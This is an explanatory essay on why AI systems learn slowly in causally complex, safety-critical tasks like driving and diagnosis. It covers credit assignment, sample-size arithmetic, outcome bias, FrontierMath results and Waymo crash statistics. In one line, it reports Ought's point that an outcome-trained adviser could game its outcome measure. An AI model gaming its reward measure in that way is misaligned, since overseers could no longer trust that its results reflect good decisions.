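# Learning from outcomes and from human correction in driving, medicine and other safety-critical tasks

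## Learning from outcomes and learning from people

A machine-learning system can get better at a task in two broad ways. It can act, record the results and do more of what went well, or it can learn from people who already know how to do the task. Most working systems mix the two. The mix matters a great deal in work such as driving or diagnosing an illness, where a mistake can kill someone and the result of a decision also depends on other people, luck and events long afterwards. In such work, results give a system little to learn from, and learning from people requires their attention. How fast AI can become good at these tasks depends largely on how serious those two difficulties are.

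### The basic terms

Researchers describe a learning system by its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and learning means changing that rule. For a chess program, the situation is the position on the board and the action is a move. For a driving system, the situation is what the cameras and other sensors detect, and the action is some amount of steering, braking or acceleration. Researchers usually write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s.

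In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and shifts its policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward can come from any source, such as a designer's rule that gives a point for every smooth lane change. A reward based on how things turned out, such as a crash, a safe arrival, a recovery or a death, is an *outcome signal*.

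*Imitation learning* does not use rewards. Developers collect records of what people did in many situations and train the policy to produce the same actions. This works even if nobody knows how the situations ended. One concern is that the policy will be no better than the people it imitates, though this claim is usually made without enough qualification.

A second, independent distinction is between judging a decision by its outcome and judging it by the process that led to it. The two verdicts sometimes disagree. Someone who runs a red light at three in the morning and gets home unharmed has made a bad decision with a good outcome, and a doctor who orders the right test may still lose the patient. The research organisation Ought applies this distinction to machine learning. Supervising outcomes means optimising a system for its empirical results, while supervising process means checking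 whether each step is right given what is known about the task. Engineers and astronomers had no record of earlier James Webb Space Telescopes to consult, but they expected the telescope to work because it was made of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

Ought illustrates the contrast with an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser trains on the returns from decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, and ends up favouring decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser copies decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools. Ought prefers the process-based adviser because it can handle long-range tasks for which no outcomes are available yet, and because it has no outcome measure to game.

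Ought concedes, however, that training on outcomes has mostly prevailed in machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on one overall measure replaced more structured systems and did much better on the standard benchmarks. So where outcomes are easy to obtain and trustworthy, learning from them tends to perform better, whether or not it is safer. Process supervision has its best chance of doing better where outcomes are scarce, late or misleading.

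A *correction* is a form of process supervision in which a person signals that an action was wrong and usually supplies a better one. The person can do this without waiting for a bad outcome such as a crash, but the correction is only as good as their understanding of the right action.

### Chess, driving and a persistent cough

Chess suits learning from outcomes about as well as any task can. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, the rules of chess but no advice on how to play well and no human games to copy.

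The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a set of move probabilities **p** and a number v, which is its prediction of the final result. The search then explores continuations from that position, with 800 simulations per move during training, and returns a second set of probabilities **π** that favours the moves it visited most. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. The rules then fix the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce the quantity

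l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for mispredicting the result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, which are usually better because the search looks ahead. The third, scaled by a constant c, stops the parameters from growing too large. The updated network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

No human judgement enters this loop. Starting from random moves, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion chess program, after four hours. The full training took nine hours and 44 million games, or roughly 1,350 games a second, which required 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the play. In a 100-game match afterwards, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, nobody had found successful rules of thumb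 for Go, so the program AlphaGo first drew its knowledge from databases of games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero then acquired its knowledge through self-play.

AlphaZero could learn chess through self-play because of several conditions, very few of which hold in driving or medicine. The rules of chess are complete, so the program can simulate the game exactly. Every game ends with an undisputed result. Only the two players' moves affect that result, and in self-play the program chooses the moves for both sides. A lost game hurts no one, so AlphaZero could play very badly for as long as it needed to.

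Nearly all car trips end safely, including many that involved a bad decision, because the car behind braked in time or a pedestrian stepped back onto the kerb. A system that treats every safe arrival as a success will count those bad decisions as good ones. It also cannot learn on public roads by crashing repeatedly, which is part of the reason the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts the more than two decades spent developing self-driving cars with the few hours AlphaZero needed for training.

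Outcomes can be even harder to learn from in diagnosis. Suppose a patient has been coughing for two months. Asthma, acid reflux, a blood-pressure drug, a lingering infection and lung cancer can all cause this. The doctor prescribes an inhaler, and four weeks later the cough appears to have gone. The inhaler may have treated asthma, or the infection may have cleared on its own. The patient may also still be coughing and have gone to a different doctor. If there was an early tumour, the cancer diagnosis may appear years later in another hospital's records, where nobody will connect it with the inhaler.

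Driving and diagnosis are *causally complex tasks*. Their results depend on many causes besides the learner's action, so a result alone does not show whether the action was good.

### Mathematics, where answers can be checked

Chess is a closed world, which could explain AlphaZero's speed, so mathematics is a better comparison. It is open-ended and people find it very hard, but it shares the feature of chess that matters here, which is that answers "can be verified automatically" (Epoch AI, *AI in math*). A developer can therefore have a model attempt enormous numbers of problems and reward the correct attempts, while a wrong answer just uses some computing time.

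AI models have improved at math very quickly. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI researchers celebrated about five years ago when a model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems, on which a group of children aged nine to 12 had scored 60%. Mint attributes the later improvement partly to the fact that math answers are either right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes.

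The clearest record at the difficult end comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 50 problems in the original July 2025 version of Tier 4, the hardest set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*. That same month, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

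These scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revised set of 43 problems that replaced the original in June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven in that revision, but the rise from 13% to 98% within about fourteen months of the set's release is too large for the corrections to explain. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it funded the benchmark and has had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original set, with their solutions. However, Epoch AI's breakdown of GPT-5.4 Pro's results shows that the model did better on the problems OpenAI could not see (55%) than on those it could (25%). With so few problems, that gap could easily be due to chance, but a leak would be expected to produce the opposite.

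It is harder to say how much of that rise came from checkable answers, because models also got bigger over the same period and companies spent more on them. Nobody ran an experiment that kept the mathematics the same but made the answers impossible to check.

Nor is a perfect check enough by itself. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To score, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored nothing. The checking was flawless, and the problems were simply too hard. Rewarding success does little for a learner that almost never succeeds. (This may date quickly: Mint credits an internal OpenAI model with solving several hundred open problems within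 a few weeks.)

### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, uses a similar contrast, between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks, to forecast AI's effect on the economy. MIT Sloan's plain-language account of his work describes a task as easy when the action is directly linked to the outcome and success is easy to measure. Its example of a hard task is diagnosing a persistent cough.

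Acemoglu's notation helps to show what goes wrong. Let X be the action, Z the context in which someone takes it, and Y the outcome. (The capital Z has nothing to do with the game result z above.) An unknown mapping f connects them:

Y = f(X, Z)

If the learner observes Y, it can estimate f from enough examples and then choose the action with the best expected outcome in each context. AlphaZero is roughly in this position. If Y is not observed, the learner has only pairs of contexts and actions, from which it can learn G, the actions that people take in each context. For the cough, Z would include the patient's age, smoking history, medicines and scans, and X would be the tests and treatments that the doctor ordered. Hospital records contain plenty of both. A system that learns G from them will order what doctors order, but the data don't show whether the doctors were right to order it.

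Learning G is imitation learning under another name, and it is what remains when the outcome signal drops out.

The distinction conflates two difficulties that can occur separately. A task may be hard because f is complicated, with many contextual factors that change which action is best, or because nobody observes Y. Go has a very complicated f, but self-play still succeeded because Y was perfect and games were easy to generate. This suggests that a missing outcome measure is harder to overcome than a complicated f, at least where the learner can practise as much as it likes. Driving doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a crash is easy to observe but rare, and it depends on much besides what the car did.

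Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. Tasks worth about 4.6% of GDP and savings of roughly 15% give a gain close to his figure of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He argues that even this could be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from easy tasks, while some of the future effects will come from hard ones. Allowing for this brings the estimate below 0.53%.

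The reduction depends on Acemoglu's assumption, which he did not measure, that AI's gain on hard tasks will be about one quarter of its gain on easy ones. His totals imply that hard tasks make up about 26% of the affected work, since 0.66 × (0.74 + 0.26 ÷ 4) is about 0.53. If he had assumed no gain on hard tasks, the total would have fallen only a little further, to about 0.49%. Almost any assumption would have produced a similar total, so the forecast is a poor guide to how hard the hard tasks are.

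The rest of the calculation is much easier to criticize. Acemoglu takes the cost savings from trials of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation systems, and he assumes that neither those savings nor the range of tasks AI can affect will change for a decade. In 2018 few people would have listed graphic design or creative writing as exposed to AI, but a few years later both were near the top of such lists. The headline figure also leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, gains from entirely new tasks and any speeding-up of science, which may well be the largest effects.

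These are good objections to 0.66% as a forecast, but weaker objections to the distinction between easy and hard tasks. A critic who expects far more from AI than Acemoglu does still has to explain how a system will learn to diagnose a cough when nobody records whether the diagnosis was right. The critic might answer that a more capable system needs fewer such records because it can reason from existing medical knowledge. That is a serious answer, and we can't tell from the forecast whether it is right.

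### The argument for slow learning

Together, these considerations form an argument that AI will be slow to learn tasks like driving and diagnosis. The argument has five premises.

Premise 1: In causally complex tasks, nobody can read the quality of an action off its result.

Premise 2: Learning such tasks by trial and error does unacceptable harm.

Premise 3: Learners therefore need human corrections.

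Premise 4: Useful corrections require *engaged supervisors*, who are scarce. These are people who follow the task closely enough to notice an error in time and have the skill and authority to correct it.

Premise 5: No substitute removes these needs.

Conclusion: Learning in causally complex, safety-critical tasks is slow.

The first premise is too strong if read literally, because a single safe trip is some evidence of good driving, though very weak, and weak evidence accumulates. The defensible version is that learning to tell good actions from bad ones by results alone would take far more *exposure* than anyone can supply in a reasonable time. Exposure is the amount of real activity, measured in miles or patients, from which a system can learn. Because the claim is about quantities, it could be true of some tasks but not others.

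The second premise does not depend on the first. Even if every result were perfectly informative, a hospital could not let a system try treatments at random to find out which ones kill people. The second premise rules out experimenting on the public, but it does not rule out learning from records of past decisions, which adds no new harm. The first premise is needed to explain why those records are not enough.

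Premise 4 also has a gap. A shortage of supervisors holds up learning only if each correction teaches the system only a little. If one correction fixed the same mistake in every car of a fleet, a few attentive people might teach the system a lot. "Slow" also needs a point of comparison. Almost anything is slow compared with learning chess in nine hours, but a system that took ten years to become a competent diagnostician would have taken about as long as a doctor does.

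The argument depends most on Premise 5. The step to Premise 3 requires it, because difficulties with results and with experiment make human corrections necessary only if there is no alternative. Premise 5 is also a universal negative, so it would be false for any task that had a faithful enough simulator or an automated supervisor that caught errors as reliably as a good human one. Mathematics already has something similar, since Lean can check the steps of a proof without a mathematician.

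## Why a result does not show which action caused it

The first premise of the argument for slow learning is that nobody can tell how good an action was from its result. Several things can separate an action from its result, and some harm learning much less than others.

### What makes a task causally complex

Suppose a driver at a side road pulls out into a gap that is slightly too small, and gets home safely. The safe arrival also depended on a dry road, good tyres and every other decision the driver made on the way. The oncoming driver eased off, which hid the mistake. Pulling out may have had later effects that the driver didn't see, such as a collision further back in the queue. Chance played a part, because the oncoming car could easily have been going a little faster. Some information was hidden, perhaps a motorcycle behind a parked van. And nobody saw what would have happened if the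 driver had waited, which is called the *counterfactual*.

The biggest obstacle is the missing counterfactual. The effect of an action is the difference between the result that followed it and the result that would have followed a different action, and only the first can be observed. If a learner could see both, with everything else held fixed, the number of other causes would hardly matter.

A task can be difficult without being causally complex. Researchers struggled for decades to predict a protein's folded shape, but a laboratory can measure the real shape and compare it with the prediction. Whether the two match depends only on the prediction.

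Randomness is a separate problem from working out which action caused a result. Good backgammon players regularly lose to bad ones because of the dice. Even so, in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon came close to the best human players after learning from games against itself. Dice are an easy kind of chance to learn from, because the odds are known exactly and another game takes little effort.

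### Sharing one result among many actions

In reinforcement learning, *credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit or blame for a result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that every success follows a vast number of internal decisions.

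The simplest solution gives every action the same share. The learner goes through an episode, such as a game or a trip, taking actions a₁ to a_T in situations s₁ to s_T, and receives a single result R at the end. It then shifts the parameters of its policy in the direction

(R − b) × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T)]

Each ∇log π term is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely in that situation, and b is the average result. The learner makes every action it took, including its mistakes, more likely after a better-than-average result and less likely after a worse-than-average one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, gives the example of an AI agent that makes one bad tool call on its third turn and then acts correctly dozens of times. The bad call and the correct actions all get the same penalty.

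This can work, because the errors average out. A blunder also occurs in successful episodes, but a bit less often than in failed ones, so over enough episodes the pushes against it outweigh the pushes in its favour. How many episodes count as enough depends on T. If each action adds an independent amount with variance σ² to the result, the result has variance Tσ², and from the point of view of any single action nearly all of that is noise. To detect an effect of size d, the learner needs a number of episodes proportional to

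Tσ²/d²

An episode with 100 actions therefore needs about 100 times as many repetitions as an episode with one, and Zhang gives the same rough factor. This factor is only a rule of thumb, because real actions are not independent and many barely affect the result.

A *value function* reduces the noise. This is a prediction v(s) of the final result from situation s, and it lets the learner judge an action as soon as the next situation, s′, appears, without waiting for the end. The learner computes the *temporal-difference error*:

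δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Here r is any reward received along the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive δ means things are going better than predicted. The learner moves v(s) slightly towards r + γv(s′), so that its next prediction from s is more accurate. It also makes the action more likely if δ was positive and less likely if δ was negative. This method is called *temporal-difference learning*, which is what the "TD" in TD-Gammon stands for.

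Suppose a backgammon player has an even chance of winning, so v = 0.50. (A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and γ is 1.) A careless move lowers v to 0.35. The opponent then rolls badly, which raises v to 0.70, and the player eventually wins. If every action gets the same credit, the careless move gets 1 − 0.50 = +0.50. The temporal-difference errors are −0.15 for the careless move, +0.35 for the opponent's roll and +0.30 for everything afterwards. These also add up to 0.50, but the careless move gets negative credit because it lowered the player's chance of winning.

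In temporal-difference learning, the learner uses its own predictions in place of real results, which is called *bootstrapping*. Pignatelli and colleagues note that bootstrapping makes estimates less noisy but also biased. If v(s′) is wrong, the error spreads to v(s). Predictions become accurate first near the end of the game, where real wins and losses correct them, and then gradually for earlier positions. The method makes better use of real results but still needs them, so a learner that has seen almost no crashes has little to correct its predictions of crashes.

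It also works badly with some kinds of delay. In a standard test, the learner must pick up a key and, much later, use it to open a door with a reward behind it. According to a survey by Pignatelli and colleagues, most methods treat closeness in time as a sign of causation, so they tend to reinforce whatever the learner did just before the reward, even if only the key mattered. The survey separates this problem from two others. In the first, actions may have little influence on the outcome because the environment is very random or success is very rare. In the second, so many paths may lead to the same outcome that no single decision is decisive, which is true of most safe car trips.

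The backgammon example was also easier than real life because the rules separate the move from the roll, so anyone can see which of them changed the odds. When a car pulls out and another driver brakes half a second later, the outcome mixes skill and luck. Some newer methods try to separate the two statistically by working out which features of the future the action did not influence. Pignatelli and colleagues think these methods come closer to measuring causes than ordinary value functions do, but they do not call the result a satisfactory measure of causal influence.

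### How many cases a small effect takes

Even a single action with an immediate result can take a lot of cases to evaluate. Suppose an action raises the rate of success from 90% to 91%, and the learner chooses at random whether to take it. A standard approximation for the number of cases needed in each arm, with and without the action, is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average success rate and d is the difference. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. It gives the learner an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while limiting the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%. With p = 0.905 and d = 0.01, the formula gives about 13,800 cases in each arm, or 27,500 altogether.

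The number of cases needed is very sensitive to d, the difference in success rate. If a blunder lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, about 33 cases in each arm are enough to detect it. If an improvement is worth a tenth of a percentage point, the learner needs 1.4 million in each arm. Learners can therefore recognize gross errors from results much more easily than fine distinctions. This limits the first premise, because a beginner could learn a fair amount from results alone, at least where beginners' mistakes are tolerable.

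A learner needs far more cases when the right action depends on the context. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they smoke or have a fever, can combine in 1,024 ways. If all the combinations were equally common and the learner had to settle the question separately for each, it would need about 28 million cases. A hospital with 100,000 patients a year would take 280 years to see that many. With twenty facts, the learner would need about 29 billion cases.

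A sensible learner would apply what it learned in one context to similar ones, as neural networks do. If the action raised the success rate by one point in every context, the original 27,500 cases would be enough to show this for all of them. But pooling cases can hide the effect of an action that helps some people and harms others. If the action adds one point to the success rate in half the contexts and subtracts one point in the other half, the average effect is zero, and a learner that pools all the cases will conclude that the action makes no difference. Pooling the right cases requires knowing which contexts are alike, which is part of what the learner has to learn.

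The calculation also assumes that the learner assigns actions at random. If it only has records of what other people chose to do, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose a log records that a driver faced 1,000 emergencies, swerved in 500, braked in the other 500 and never hit anything. The driver could see the surrounding traffic, but the log does not record it.

In one possible world, a lorry was close behind whenever the driver swerved, so braking would have caused a crash, while swerving would have been just as safe in the emergencies where the driver braked. A system that always swerved would never crash, and a system that always braked would crash half the time. In another possible world, there was a car alongside whenever the driver braked, so swerving would have caused a crash, while braking would have been safe every time. Now the system that always swerves crashes half the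 time. The log is identical in both worlds. Zhang proves the general result with an example of the same form: when something hidden influences the choice, the recorded history, actions and rewards may not reveal even whether an action helps or harms. (In patient records this problem is known as confounding.)

### Kind and wicked environments

The same arithmetic applies to people, yet some become experts. The psychologist Robin Hogarth explained this by distinguishing *kind* learning environments from *wicked* ones. According to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), on the teaching blog Learning Spy, feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and missing or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is meteorology, where forecasters have plenty of current data and good knowledge of how weather systems develop.

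His best example of a wicked environment is a physician in the early twentieth century who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and the patients then developed typhoid. He was causing the disease, but every result seemed to confirm his skill, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

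A later paper on the idea, whose abstract Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. In a kind environment, the two match. When they don't, even accurate feedback can mislead people, which is a failure the typhoid story doesn't cover. For example, a driver who learned on dry roads got accurate feedback about driving on them, but none about driving on ice.

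Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Klein had spent his studying people with impressively good intuitions, such as fire commanders. In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, because there were real cues and the nurses had seen many sick babies.

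Kahneman and Klein think people can develop expertise in tasks that involve chance. They count poker and bridge as regular environments because a player can learn to recognise a good bet, even though some good bets lose. But they do not trust a trader's intuition about a particular share, because if public information predicted the price, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

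It can be hard to tell whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein discuss a long study in which political experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the world is too unpredictable for such forecasts. But the failure could also mean that these experts had learned badly. Without an independent measure of how predictable politics is, the explanation risks being circular.

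An earlier review of occupations listed physicians and nurses both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. A doctor may be excellent at diagnoses that a test confirms within a day and poor at those whose outcomes the doctor never learns. The doctor will not necessarily feel less sure about the second kind, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. If a system learns from doctors' judgments, it therefore matters a lot which judgments it learns from.

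### Outcome bias

People also tend to judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

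The experimenters asked students to rate the thinking behind a decision that was the same in both versions of a case. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher. When the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the outcomes were good.

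The students' judgments may have been reasonable, since a death might suggest that the physician had missed something or operated badly. Baron and Hershey addressed this in their fourth experiment by telling 29 participants that the physician knew nothing they didn't and that other staff performed the operation. They still found a bias of about 3 points on a scale from −30 to 30, even after excluding answers from people who thought outcomes should count. The participants also predicted that the unlucky physicians would be less competent in future.

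In the third experiment, people rated decisions about gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A win raised the rating of the decision to gamble by about 10 points on the same scale. When someone had turned a gamble down, participants also learned whether it would have paid off, which changed their ratings by 5 points. The experimenters say they could not have run this test with medical cases, because in those "the foregone outcome is usually unknown".

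The fifth experiment is the most striking, because students preferred a lucky classmate to one who had decided better. They read about a classmate who drew a card from one of two decks, with a prize for a red card. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one condition, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, since a black card is some evidence that the unknown deck is a bad one. When the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let them choose on their behalf and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

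This bias may arise partly because an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. The second experiment tested this by asking 41 participants how much each argument for and against a decision mattered. The outcome shifted their ratings when a physician chose surgery but not when the patient did, so this effect explains at most some of the bias. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more likely once it has happened, may also contribute, but Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that outcome and hindsight effects were independent.

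The original study had only twenty students, but a much larger one found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, following a plan they registered in advance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could try to match an earlier answer. The bias was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

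Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when a series of similar decisions makes it possible to estimate the odds. Outcome bias is giving a single result the weight of a long series. People who collect human judgments to train a driving or diagnostic system can easily guard against it by getting each judgment before the judge learns what happened.

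### The objection from long games

Reinforcement learning has succeeded at long games, which is a good objection to much of this section. If a single result at the end reveals so little about individual actions, it should have failed. Programs have mastered Go, where a game often lasts more than 200 moves, by playing against themselves and learning from wins and losses. Language models are an even harder case. Zhang describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by rewarding correct final answers to mathematical problems. The model's solutions to one hard competition averaged about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and all the tokens in a solution received the same credit. By the rule of thumb above, this training should have failed. Zhang's explanation is that only a few of those tokens are critical decisions.

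The objection is correct that a learner can sometimes learn a long sequence of actions from a single final result. But in the games, the learner had unlimited trials, a correct simulator, an undisputed score and the ability to reset, which made up for how little information each result gave.

The resets mattered most, because they let AlphaZero's search try one move, return to the same position and see what another move led to. Zhang shows that if a learner restores the same state, takes each of two actions from it and continues under the same conditions, the average difference between the results is an unbiased estimate of the effect. If the learner can also replay the same random events, it needs far fewer cases. Suppose again that an action raises success from 90% to 91%, and that it never turns a success into a failure. In paired replays it changes one result in every hundred, so 300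 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it make a difference at least once, compared with the 27,500 cases the learner needed without replays.

Even 27,500 games would have taken AlphaZero only about 20 seconds. But if a simulator is inaccurate, resetting it and trying another action gives precise results that may not hold in the real world. A driving company can't return a real car to the same junction, with the oncoming driver in the same state of mind, and have it wait this time, and a hospital can't return a patient to the day of the first appointment.

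Mathematics largely shares these advantages, which helps explain why R1's training worked. A developer can easily stop a model partway through a solution and have it finish many times from that point. Math-Shepherd, a method that Zhang describes, tests each step this way and marks it as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer.

AI agents that browse websites and use software are an intermediate case. They may take 100 turns or more, and a live website does not always return to its earlier state. Zhang cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which training on the final result alone failed to produce effective behaviour over many turns, or produced agents that kept repeating themselves. Two papers from 2026 still treat this as unsolved. *From Outcomes to Steps* calls assigning credit reliably to intermediate actions a central challenge, especially for decisions far from the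 end, and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* starts from the premise that rewarding outcomes alone is too coarse for long tasks. All of these papers propose a solution, so their writers have some reason to emphasise the problem.

The remedies seem to help. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for the individual step. The weighting depends on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response, on the theory that surprising responses mark the decisions that matter. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on a set of simulated household tasks and a simulated shopping task. An agent can fail any number of times in these simulations, so the results don't show how much a learner that must avoid failure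 would benefit from better credit assignment.

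## Driving: serious errors are too rare to learn from directly

A driving company can't replay a dangerous moment on a real road, so a system that learns from crashes has to wait for them to happen. This takes a long time because serious crashes are rare, even when people drive. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) give these figures in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of how far automated cars would have to drive before anyone could tell whether they were safer than human drivers.

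### How many miles it takes

Suppose the chance of a death is r in each mile, and one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the usual standard is to reject any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. That means e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so rn must be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A clean record therefore supports a rate below r, with 95% confidence, when

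n ≥ 3/r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

A clean record of that length shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To show that its death rate is lower than the human rate H by a fraction A, the fleet needs roughly

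n = (1 − A)/(A²H) × (1.645 + 0.842)²

The last bracket uses the same 5% and 80% standards as the earlier formula for small effects. For an improvement of 20%, the required distance is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the same 100 cars. For an improvement of 5%, it is 215 billion miles. Most of the increase comes from the A² in the denominator, which roughly quadruples the distance when the improvement is halved.

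Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". But their formula gives much smaller distances for more common events. Showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries takes 161 million miles, about a seventieth of the distance needed to show the same improvement in deaths. Large improvements also take far fewer miles to show than small ones.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven far enough to use the easier version of the test. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer (55 fewer) that caused a serious injury or a death.

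The headline figures omit the number of serious crashes, but it can be calculated. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, and 55 is 94.82% of 58, which leaves three. The percentages for each city imply that one happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, though zero is implausible.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because crash rates vary a lot from place to place. (The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.) Many people never report minor injuries to the police, so the researchers assume that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raise the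 human rate to account for them. They make no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers. They count crashes no matter who caused them.

The method is careful but has several limits. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so the comparison does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. The benchmark can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also labels a crash "unknown" if it has not yet obtained the police report. With so few serious crashes, three more confirmed cases would double the count, although the reduction would still be 90%.

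Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates, because nobody inside them can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint analysing federal crash reports from all operators of automated cars, found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. Among crashes above a fixed level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This is good support for the overall reduction, though empty seats probably still explain some of the fall in injuries.

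The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that its researchers examined 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads and judged only 22% serious enough for a police report. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of these serious crashes, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. For injury crashes alone, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

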